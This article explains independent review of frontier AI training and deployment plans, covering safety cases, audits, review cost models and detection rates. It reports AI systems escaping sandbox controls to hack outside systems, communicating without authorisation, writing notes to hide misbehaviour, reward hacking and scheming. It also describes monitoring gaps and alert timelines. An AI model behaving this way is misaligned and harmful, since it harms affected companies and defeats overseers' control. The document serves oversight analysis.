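# Independent Review of Frontier AI Training and Deployment Plans

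## What is an independent review of a training or deployment plan?

In an independent review of a training or deployment plan, people who did not write the plan check it for serious errors, meaning flaws that would cause major harm if the project went ahead unchanged. Some reviewers work for the AI developer and some do not. Developers here are companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The plan is the developer's written account of what it intends to train or deploy, what safeguards it will use, and under what conditions it would stop. Engineers, doctors and financial auditors have long reviewed their peers' work in similar ways. The idea became prominent in public discussion of AI in the second half of 2026, after models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

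### The life of a model, and where the decisions fall

A frontier model begins with pre-training. The developer starts with a large neural network, which is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights bit by bit until the network predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing. This takes thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

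Post-training is supposed to fix that. Engineers usually train the model first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. A grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader is flawed, the model can learn to score well without doing the task, which engineers call reward hacking.

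During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, that engineers can return to later. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a proposal from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, describes how a developer that notices a problem mid-run may fix the faulty grader and restart from a point before the problem began. A checkpoint is also a working model, so staff can test it or start using it while training continues.

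Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems. It often starts well before public release, and some models are never released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Engineers in other fields call such a point a gate, which a project may not pass until the review is complete.

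Developers make many decisions besides whether to train a model and whether to deploy it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company delayed the start of its largest planned RL run and paused RL training on other models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a model built for long tasks from the employees who were trying it, then later restored limited access. In 2026, OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. After release, UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, suggests new tests when a developer makes a significant change to a system, such as connecting it to web search. At any of these points, someone can write down what the company intends to do and why, and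 someone else can read that plan before the company acts.

### Testing, reviewing, auditing, approving

People use the word "evaluation" for several different jobs. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* uses it for tests of what a model can do, tests for bad behaviour, and assessments of a company's safety protocols. OpenAI's postponed RL run can illustrate the differences. In August 2026, the company said it would first train at a smaller scale and gather more evidence about how its models behave, and it described the isolation and monitoring it now required.

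Testing a model means giving it questions or situations and recording what it does. The big training run has not started, so there is no model from it to test yet. Testers can work with its smaller predecessors now and with its checkpoints later. Each test produces a finding about one model in one setting. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make such results informative outside the settings of the test.

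Reviewing the plan means reading what the developer intends to do and asking whether its reasons are sound. For example, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If the alert is of the most urgent kind, the staff on call have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false, and otherwise they are to pause the activity. Without testing the model, a reviewer can ask what counts as conclusive, how much a fast model could do in that hour, and who responds overnight. The reviewer could also ask which workloads the monitors cover. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring internal deployment and frontier RL runs, and it left some other training and use of models with tools unmonitored. A test of the model would not have revealed this gap, because it lay in the company's arrangements.

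A developer can also write out its reasons as a formal argument, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. AI developers now also use them for training and internal use. For the RL run, the top claim might be that no model in training can do serious damage outside its sandbox, the isolated computer on which it works. Narrower claims would support it: the isolation holds against a model this capable, the monitors detect escape attempts, and staff stop the run in time. Each narrower claim needs evidence. A reviewer can dispute the evidence, or accept it and dispute that the narrower claims establish the top claim, for example because all the safeguards depend on one piece of software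 and would fail together.

An auditor compares what a company does with a written standard. For the RL run, an auditor would check the records to see whether alerts went out within 30 minutes, staff paused when the rule required it, and every workload had the isolation the company requires. An audit is the only one of the four activities that can establish whether a company follows its own rules from month to month. But a company can pass an audit even if the standard is too weak, unless the auditor is also asked to assess the standard.

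Approval is the decision to go ahead, made by whoever has the authority and will be held responsible. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, notes that the committee can also require measures against a risk. Leaders can approve a plan that reviewers disliked. An outside organisation that has tested a model or read a safety case has not approved anything, though a company's announcement may well leave readers thinking it has.

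### Degrees of independence

The least independent reviewer who still counts as independent is a colleague who did not write the plan. This colleague knows the work and will catch mistakes, but usually has the same manager and deadline as the author. A reviewer from another team has a different manager, but both managers probably report to the same chief executive, who may badly want the training run to start.

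Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed in 2023 that AI developers set up an internal audit function, as banks and other large companies have. This team of employees would work independently of senior management, continually assess how the company manages risk, and report directly to the board of directors. It would give the board a source of information other than the executives it supervises, and give employees somewhere to take their concerns. But Schuett found little empirical evidence for the benefits, and thought they would depend heavily on whether the auditors were able and willing to find fault.

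Apollo Research gives three reasons to involve outside bodies in training runs: developers have little commercial incentive to look for problems that do not show in the product, outsiders have little reason to trust a company's assessment of itself, and a specialist can apply what it learns at one developer to its work with others. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the second reason seems hard to dispute.

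An outside reviewer is not necessarily independent. Developers decide whom to let in and on what terms, so they "have all the bargaining power", as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR. When Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026 for a team of evaluators inside the company, Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other firms. Personal ties can also make reviewers less independent. Robin Bloomfield, whose career has included nuclear safety, pointed out that people with enough expertise to judge this work will probably have crossed paths with the people they judge.

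A government has the best claim to independence from the company, and it can compel access if the law allows, though often the law does not. For example, the US government's review of frontier models, the subject of Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), is voluntary.

Distance also has a disadvantage, since the people furthest from the plan tend to know least about it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but cannot replace them, because internal teams know their own systems much better. An industry body could be expected to take that view, but it is probably right that internal teams know more. Embedded evaluators are an attempt to combine independence with inside knowledge. Another organisation employs them, but they work inside the developer with access close to that of an employee.

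### Why the finished model came to seem too late

For some years, outside scrutiny of a frontier model mostly meant testing a near-final version shortly before release. Apollo Research noted that this had become largely standard practice by mid-2026, though two years earlier nobody could be sure it would catch on. Such a test may protect the public from a bad release, but it does nothing about a model the company is already using internally.

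OpenAI ran into this with its model for long tasks. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI built new tests based on them. In a much worse case the same month, July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

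According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver of the incident was a research model that the company never intended to release, so a check at release would never have applied to it. The harm also happened during a test with reduced safeguards, so the testing was itself hazardous and needed a plan.

The course of events depended on the company's procedures as much as on the model. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. An internal team had seen warning signs as early as late May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the first response in July. Nobody can show that a reviewer would have asked the right question beforehand, though that is easy to imagine in hindsight.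 Still, the rules for who must tell whom and what stops a test belong in the plan, and people assigned to test the finished model have no particular reason to examine them.

About two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Apollo Research had published a different argument for checking models during training. It is concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and conceals its intentions or abilities. A scheming model escapes detection in the final checkpoint only if it never visibly misbehaves under effective oversight and people cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do without that oversight. An earlier checkpoint may not meet both conditions, so a worrying tendency could be visible midway through training but hidden by the end. Apollo is very uncertain how much easier detection would be during training, and it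 grants that checking earlier will not help if scheming is undetectable throughout. Still, it thinks a plausible chance that earlier checks would help is enough to justify them.

Apollo proposes that outsiders examine the training run as well as the resulting model, in any of three ways. They can test intermediate checkpoints, inspect what went into training (including the tasks, the graders and the records of the model's attempts), or review the developer's log of each intervention it made during the run and what prompted it. The log is useful because fixes that are each sensible can add up to a bad result. For example, if engineers repeatedly respond to alarming passages in a model's written reasoning by training it on examples of nicer reasoning, they may end up with a model whose reasoning only looks nice. Of the three methods, reviewing the log is the closest to reviewing a plan, although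 the log covers decisions the developer has already made.

### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators are to check that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training pipelines and processes as well as completed models. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day, in a post quoted by Financial Express, that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same". Many safety researchers thought the agreements OpenAI signed in November fell well short of that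 commitment, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers each company is to have: internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps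 into laws", as quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The Accord has an outsider check whether controls work, as an auditor would, but none of its four layers has an outsider read a plan before a training run begins. Amodei's evaluators come closer to reviewing plans because their remit includes the training process. Neither promise gives outsiders the power to approve a plan, so the company still decides.

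In early December the six companies agreed that each would form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each is also to have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

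## How error-prone must plans be for a review to be worth its cost?

A review takes time and money whether or not the plan is flawed. It prevents harm only if the plan contains a serious error, a reviewer finds it, and the developer then fixes it. The break-even error rate is the share of plans with serious errors above which a review is worth more than it costs. The calculation is short, but most of its inputs are hard to estimate.

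### Deriving the break-even rate

Let p be the error rate, the share of plans that contain a serious error before review. A review finds the error with probability d, the detection rate, and the developer acts on the finding with probability a. Acting averts a loss L but costs r in repairs, so the gain is L − r. The average gain per reviewed plan is therefore p·d·a·(L − r).

The remaining plans, a share of 1 − p, are sound. With probability f, the false alarm rate, the review holds up a sound plan anyway, which costs W in idle chips, idle staff and lost ground to competitors. Every review also costs c, which covers the reviewers' time, the authors' time and any delay that the review adds even if nobody finds anything. So the average net value of a review is

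p·d·a·(L − r) − (1 − p)·f·W − c

Setting this to zero and moving everything with a p in it to one side gives p·[d·a·(L − r) + f·W] = c + f·W. The break-even error rate, p*, is therefore

p* = (c + f·W) / (d·a·(L − r) + f·W)

L should include only the loss that the developer's other measures would not prevent. If a monitoring system would stop half of the resulting accidents, L is half as large. If c is more than d·a·(L − r), the formula gives a rate above 100%, so the review would not be worth its cost even if every plan were flawed.

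### An example with illustrative numbers

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a review costs $3m and delays one sound plan in ten, at a cost of $50m per delay. False alarms then cost an average of f·W = $5m per sound plan, which is more than the review itself. Suppose also that the review finds half of the serious errors and the developer acts on 80% of the findings. Then d·a = 0.4, so a review leads to a repair in 40% of flawed plans.

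If L − r is $1bn, the break-even rate is 8/405, or about 2%. A developer with a 5% error rate would gain about $12m per review on average, and one with a 1% error rate would lose about $4m. The break-even rate rises to about 18% if L − r is $100m and falls to about 0.2% if it is $10bn. The table changes one input at a time, starting from the $1bn case.

| Change to the example | Break-even error rate |
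|---|---|
| No change | 2.0% |
| Loss averted, net of repair, is $100m | 18% |
| Loss averted, net of repair, is $10bn | 0.2% |
| Reviewers find a quarter of errors instead of half | 3.9% |
| Developer acts on one finding in five | 7.6% |
| Review holds up three sound plans in ten | 4.3% |
| Each false alarm costs $500m | 12% |
| Review costs $25m | 7.4% |
| No false alarms | 0.75% |

The formula multiplies d, a and L − r together, so halving any one of them roughly doubles the break-even rate. In practice L matters most, because informed people can disagree about it by a factor of a hundred or more. Better reviewers can make only a limited difference, since finding all of the errors instead of half would cut the break-even rate from 2% to 1%.

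The chance that the developer acts on a finding deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it can fall close to zero. OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert that preceded the Hugging Face breach, and a review would be worth very little if its findings met the same response. Schuett (2023) warned in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that senior management can capture internal auditors, which would lower a and probably d.

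The fees for a review are likely to be small next to the cost of delay. To investigate the July 2026 incident, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. Even at $5,000 per person per day, their time on site would cost at most $90,000, although the analysis and writing must have taken longer. The cost of writing up the plan need not count if the developer has to do it anyway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

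A review costs much more if it delays the run. If a two-week hold, such as OpenAI's pause in RL training after the incident, costs $50m, or about $3.6m a day, a review that delays a run by a week would cost about $25m. The break-even rate would then be 7% instead of 2%. Reviewing while engineers are still preparing the run is much cheaper.

The detection rate and the false alarm rate are also linked, because a stricter reviewer finds more errors and raises more false alarms. Suppose a stricter reviewer raises the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.7 and the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.3. With L − r at $1bn, the stricter reviewer is the better choice only if more than about 6% of plans are flawed. In this example, if between 2% and 6% of plans are flawed, a review is worth its cost but the more lenient reviewer is the better choice.

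### Deming's rule for inspecting parts

Factories have long faced a simpler version of this problem. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician famous for his work on quality control, gave a rule for it in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the reasoning. A company buys parts, a share p of which are defective, and can either inspect every part on arrival or send them all straight to the production line. Inspecting a part costs k1. If a defective part gets into a product, taking the product apart, repairing it and retesting it costs k2. Either way, the company has to replace the defective part, at a cost of k.

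The average cost per part is k1 + p·k with full inspection and p·(k2 + k) with no inspection. The replacement cost k cancels, so inspection is cheaper when p is greater than k1/k2. This is the break-even formula for a perfect review, in which reviewers find every error (d = 1), the developer acts on every finding (a = 1), and nobody raises a false alarm (f = 0). The formula then becomes p* = c/(L − r). Substituting k1 for c, k2 + k for the loss L, and k for the repair r gives p* = k1/k2.

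One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that spent 30 cents to test each integrated circuit. Fixing a bad circuit later cost $30, so testing would pay if more than 1% of circuits were defective. Only 0.015% were, so the company was wasting almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 of them. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even error rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so the store did best by checking every transaction.

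People call this the all-or-none rule because inspecting only a sample is never the cheapest option. If every part is equally likely to be defective and inspecting one saves money, then so does inspecting each of the others. The rule holds only if the supplier's process is stable, and SPC for Excel advises companies that have stopped inspecting to keep checking enough parts to confirm that the process is still stable.

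Frontier training is not a stable process in this sense. Some car parts suppliers can deliver a million units in a row without a defect, but Michel Baudin points out in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) that nobody should expect this in high-technology industries, where products are obsolete by the time the processes are mature. A developer's next large run will probably use a more capable model and new training methods, so its past error rate is a weak guide. Applying one error rate to every plan also makes little sense, because a plan to repeat a familiar procedure on a small model might fall below the break-even rate while a plan for the first run with a new kind of training environment is far above it.

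Deming did not believe that real inspection was perfect, and he wrote *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector* (1972) partly to show how much its results depend on the inspector. In the $1bn example, a perfect review would break even at an error rate of 0.3%. Missed errors and ignored findings raise this to 0.75%, and false alarms raise it further to 2%. Using Deming's simple ratio for an AI review would therefore understate the break-even rate by a factor of more than six.

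### What the information is worth

Decision analysis, the formal study of choices under uncertainty, values a review for the information it provides. The value of information is the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it. Information that could not change the decision has no value in this sense. If the chief executive will start the run whatever the reviewers find, then a is zero and the review is worth nothing as a guide to that decision.

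At an error rate of 2% and with $1bn at stake, a review can be worth at most p·(L − r) = $20m per plan. Reaching that maximum would require a reviewer who always knew whether a plan was flawed and a developer that always listened. The review in the example secures $8m of the $20m and loses $4.9m to false alarms, leaving $3.1m against a cost of $3m. Most of the potential value is lost to missed errors, ignored findings and false alarms, so improving a review can be worth more than adding another one.

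All of this assumes that the developer would go ahead without a review. Sometimes the default is to wait, as with OpenAI's postponed RL run. A review can then be valuable because it clears a sound plan sooner. The main danger also changes, since a reviewer who misses an error may let a flawed plan proceed when it would otherwise have stayed on hold.

### What incident reports can tell us about the error rate

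No developer appears to have published the share of its training plans that contained serious errors, though developers do publish incident reports. In September 2026, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of misalignment, meaning model behaviour that people did not intend. OpenAI warned that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

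This warning seems right. Somebody has to notice an incident and flag it, and then OpenAI's technical staff decide whether to publish it. The industry has no common standard for disclosure, and Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had all reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A company that reports many incidents may just be looking harder or being more honest. Outside investigators may not see everything either. For the July incident, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted, although the agents' unauthorised communication had begun in May.

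Some reports contain rates, but not of flawed plans. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that in 2.15% of the working summaries it monitored, the model had written instructions to itself to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. For GPT-6 Astra the figure was 0.27%, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. The 2.15% figure isn't comparable with the 2% break-even rate in the example, because one flaw in one plan could produce thousands of such summaries, and a good plan might expect some of them and have safeguards ready.

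Known cases of accidentally graded reasoning come closer to a count of flawed runs. OpenAI had a policy against showing graders a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), during RL, because the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system found this had happened anyway in the training of at least five released models, though not GPT-5.5. At Anthropic, graders had access to the reasoning in 8% of the RL episodes for three models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

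Two leading developers made the same mistake in training at least eight models between them. This suggests that departures from the intended training process are common, probably affecting well over 2% of runs. Whether these errors were serious is much less clear. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor. Redwood mostly agreed, but saw perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned not to mention worrying goals. The fault may also have been in the execution rather than the plan. A reviewer could have caught the problem only by asking how the company would know if a grader was shown the models' reasoning.

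Incident reports can at least give a lower bound on the error rate. Suppose the July incident came from one seriously flawed plan, and that OpenAI made 50 comparable decisions that year. Its error rate would then be at least 2%. But looking only at the company that had the accident biases the estimate upward. If five developers each made 50 such decisions and only one plan was seriously flawed, the rate would be 0.4%. It would be higher, perhaps much higher, if other plans had serious flaws that caused no harm only by luck. These are guesses, but they suggest that a review at the example's cost is probably worth it with $10bn at stake, quite possibly worth it with $1bn, and hard to justify with $100m unless plans are much worse than the known incidents indicate.

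A developer with no incidents cannot conclude that its error rate is zero. Baudin judges suppliers with perfect records using a formula from the mathematician Laplace. If every error rate seemed equally likely at the outset, then after n sound deliveries the chance that the next one is flawed is 1/(n + 2). For a developer with ten sound plans, this is about 8%, and it would take about 50 to get below 2%. That initial assumption is pessimistic, but someone who initially expected an error rate of about 5% could still need around 30 sound plans to get below 2%. Satō (1977), in *Separated Effects of a Cost Function and a Prior Distribution*, noted the general difficulty that such methods can find the inspection policy with the lowest expected cost only after someone specifies their prior belief about the defect rate.

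The developer would also need to know that its past plans were sound. If one plan in ten contains a serious error and reviewers find half of these errors, there is still a 36% chance that they find nothing in 20 plans. Even so, the first reviews are worth more than the formula gives, because they provide evidence about the error rate that the developer would otherwise get only from accidents, and this evidence helps it decide whether to continue the reviews.

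### When the possible loss is catastrophic

Some people think a frontier training run could lead to a catastrophe costing a trillion dollars or more. With L − r at $1 trillion and the other numbers unchanged, the break-even rate is 0.002%, or one plan in 50,000. Even a reviewer who caught only 1% of serious errors would be worth hiring if the error rate were above about 0.1%.

This argument justifies too many reviews when the stakes are very high. Suppose that 5% of plans are flawed and that each new reviewer finds half of what the earlier ones missed. With $1bn at stake, the second review adds about $3m in net value and the third loses about $2m, so the developer should stop at two. The same calculation justifies thirteen reviews in a row when $1 trillion is at stake. No developer could find enough qualified people to do that for every plan, and real reviewers tend to miss the same errors,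 so later reviews would find less than the calculation assumes.

If qualified people are scarce, their pay is a poor measure of what a review costs. A better measure is the value of the work they would otherwise have done. In the example, the first review of a plan lowers the chance of disaster by p·d·a, which is two percentage points at an error rate of 5%. Suppose the same people could instead build a monitor that lowers the chance by half a point in each of the next ten runs. The monitor is the better use of their time, because its reductions add up to five points. As long as both projects reduce the risk of the same disaster, the size of the loss, L, doesn't affect which is better, so people who disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be can still agree on what the reviewers should work on.

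OpenAI's system for detecting graded reasoning is a real example of the alternative. Once built, it can scan every later run, whereas a human reviewer has to start again with each plan. Deming would probably have approved, because he wanted companies to improve the process instead of relying on inspection to catch its mistakes. Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts* quotes his summary of the usual practice as "you burn the toast, I'll scrape".

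But prevention also fails, and somebody has to notice when it does. OpenAI's policy against grading reasoning was a preventive measure, and it failed for several models before a check revealed the failure. Baudin (2012) observes in *Deming's Point 3 of 14* that carmakers still test every engine, although they long ago accepted the idea of building quality into the process. Automated checks are also limited to problems that somebody has thought of. For a new kind of training run, the first careful human review is probably a better use of a week than most alternatives. The case for a third or fourth review is much weaker.

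### Authors who expect a checker

Knowing that a plan will be reviewed may also lead its authors to check it less carefully themselves, especially near a deadline. In the 1960s, American manufacturers ran campaigns against workers' belief that mistakes did not matter because inspectors would catch them.

A small increase in carelessness can cancel the benefit of reviews. In the example, reviews lead to the repair of 40% of flawed plans, so the other 60% go ahead unrepaired. If the error rate is 3% without reviews and rises to 5% with them, 3% of all plans still go ahead with a serious error. The developer has paid for the reviews, the false alarms and the extra repairs, and is no safer. More generally, reviews stop reducing the number of flawed plans that go ahead once the error rate has risen by a factor of 1/(1 − d·a). That factor is about 1.7 here, but only 1.25 if reviews lead to the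 repair of 20% of flawed plans. Weak reviews are therefore the most vulnerable to this effect, and they may also be the most common.

Review could instead reduce errors in first drafts. Few engineers want a colleague to find an embarrassing flaw in their plan, and writing for a sceptical reader can expose gaps before anyone else sees the draft. It is unclear which effect is larger at AI developers. A company could investigate by recording how many serious errors reviewers find in each team's first drafts. If the number rises after reviews begin, teams may be relying on reviewers to catch their mistakes, although the reviewers may also be getting better at finding them.

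### Who pays and who benefits

So far L has included everyone's losses, but a developer deciding whether to pay for a review will mostly consider its own. It bears almost all of c and W, while much of L may fall on other companies and the public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders bear the risks of these systems but have little ability to scrutinise or contest what developers do.

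Suppose L − r is $1bn for society as a whole but only $100m for the developer. Society's break-even rate is then 2% and the developer's is 18%. If 5% of plans are flawed, a review is worth about $12m to society but leaves the developer about $6m worse off. A company that cared only about its own finances would decline the review even if it estimated all of these figures correctly.

The same gap affects whether developers fix the flaws that a review finds. If a flaw would cost the public $1bn and the developer $100m, and the repair costs $150m, the developer has a financial reason to ignore a finding it knows is correct. A law that required reviews but did not require companies to respond to them could therefore leave many correctly identified flaws unrepaired.

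The developer's share of the loss is hard to estimate. An accident can bring lawsuits, new regulation and a long halt to training. Baudin thinks that damage to reputation is most of what an ordinary manufacturer loses by letting a defect through, and that this damage is hard to quantify. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its share of the loss from the largest accidents must be small.

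Part of W is a cost to the developer but not to society, because any customers the developer loses to a rival during a delay are the rival's gain. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and later cited the competitive cost as a reason for standards that would apply to every developer, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in having its rivals slow down too, but its argument is sound, because each developer loses less ground by waiting for a review if every other developer has to wait as well.

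This is the case for outside pressure, which governments could apply by requiring reviews, or by making developers bear more of the loss and letting them decide whether to get one. Brundage and colleagues favour using public procurement, with audit requirements for companies that sell AI to the government and explicit insurance against AI-related risks. Insurance would help with accidents larger than a company could pay for, if insurers charged less when a developer's plans were safer. To set those prices, an insurer would need its own estimate of the error rate, which would give it a reason to pay for reviews.

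Outside pressure can also lead to too many reviews. A regulator who would take the blame for an accident but loses nothing from delay has the opposite bias from the developer, and will tend to ask for reviews even when the error rate is below society's break-even rate. Delays also harm the public if they hold back a useful medical or scientific tool. Whoever sets the requirement should have to estimate c and W as well as L, and publish the estimates so that developers and their critics can dispute them.

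## How many errors do reviewers catch?

The break-even formula needs a detection rate, and nobody seems to have published one for AI training plans. The nearest evidence comes from reviews of computer programs, medical papers and X-ray images, where measured rates run from about 20% to more than 90%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the reviewers had to look for and how researchers counted the errors that every reviewer missed.

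### Inspecting software

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Michael Fagan, 1976) describes how IBM inspected programs before running them. Fagan defined an inspection's detection efficiency as the errors it finds divided by all the errors in the product beforehand. Nobody knows that total when the inspection takes place, so Fagan had to add up the errors people found later.

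One of his cases was a 4,439-line program at the insurer Aetna. Three to five people inspected the design and then the code, and they found 38 errors per thousand lines. The programmers' own tests found another 8. Nobody found any more in acceptance testing or in the first six months of use, so the inspections had caught 38 of every 46 errors, or 82%. In a case from systems programming, which is harder, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. Both figures are upper limits, since the totals leave out errors that nobody noticed.

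These inspections were demanding, and the whole process took 90 to 100 person-hours for systems programming. A team usually had four members: the designer, the programmer, a tester and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each member first studied the documents alone, using a list of the most common recent errors and how to spot them. The programmer then explained the work to the others, who noted errors but did not try to fix them. Fagan limited sessions to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that.

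Later evidence gives a lower figure for the average review. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that reviews caught 31% to 93% of defects across numerous studies, with a median of around 60%.

But most of those defects were probably minor. Boehm and Basili also cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. A reviewer could find 60% of the defects in such a product and miss all the ones that caused most of the downtime. For a training plan, only the detection rate for serious errors matters much, and the software averages are little help in estimating it.

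### Planted errors in medical papers

Researchers often don't know how many errors a document contains, but they can avoid this problem by adding errors themselves. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of about two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this result.

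In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report a larger trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal. They planted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors concerning the context of the study.

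Some reviewers received training between papers, in a workshop or from a self-study package, but the training had only a slight effect. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a nonprofit that promotes openness in scientific publishing, the trained reviewers found more errors at first, but the gain had disappeared six months later.

Reviewers in these experiments may have noticed more than they reported. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor who took part in one, wrote to *Times Higher Education* that she had sent back a quick paragraph with enough criticism to have the paper rejected. Nobody asked her for a fuller list. If many reviewers did the same, the error counts understate how often they recognised a bad paper, which was arguably their job.

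This can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who did not reject a paper had no reason to stop early, yet in the BMJ trial they found fewer errors than those who rejected it. The error that reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which can ruin a trial. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified this error, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

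Reviewers given a narrower task get very different results. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. Each took a short online course, then used a tool to check whether one real manuscript contained specific pieces of information. They were supposed to spend at most half an hour on it. Two experienced specialists assessed the same manuscripts to provide the right answers.

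The novices caught 86% of the incompletely reported items, while the journals' usual reviewers caught 20%, even with all their reports on a manuscript combined. The novices also noticed 61% of the cases in which the authors had changed the trial's main outcome after registering it, compared with 11% for the usual reviewers.

The comparison is biased in the tool's favor, because nobody had told the usual reviewers to check these items, and Chauvin and colleagues counted any problem they didn't mention as a miss. The novices also wrongly faulted 39% of the adequately reported items, compared with 23% for the usual reviewers. Still, experts who read a document without specific questions in mind seem to overlook gaps that a beginner with a checklist can find in half an hour.

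### Is a training plan more like a program or a paper?

A training plan probably has more in common with the medical papers. It is largely prose, nobody can run it to see whether it fails, and its worst flaw may be an omission. In the BMJ trial's terms, whether a monitoring system covers every workload is a question of context, the category where the reviewers did worst.

In other ways, plan reviewers should have an easier time. They can question the authors and ask for internal data. They are paid to spend days on the task, whereas journal reviewers usually work unpaid in their spare hours. They also know that a mistake could do great harm. But nobody has read hundreds of plans for frontier training runs, the way a journal reviewer has read hundreds of clinical trials.

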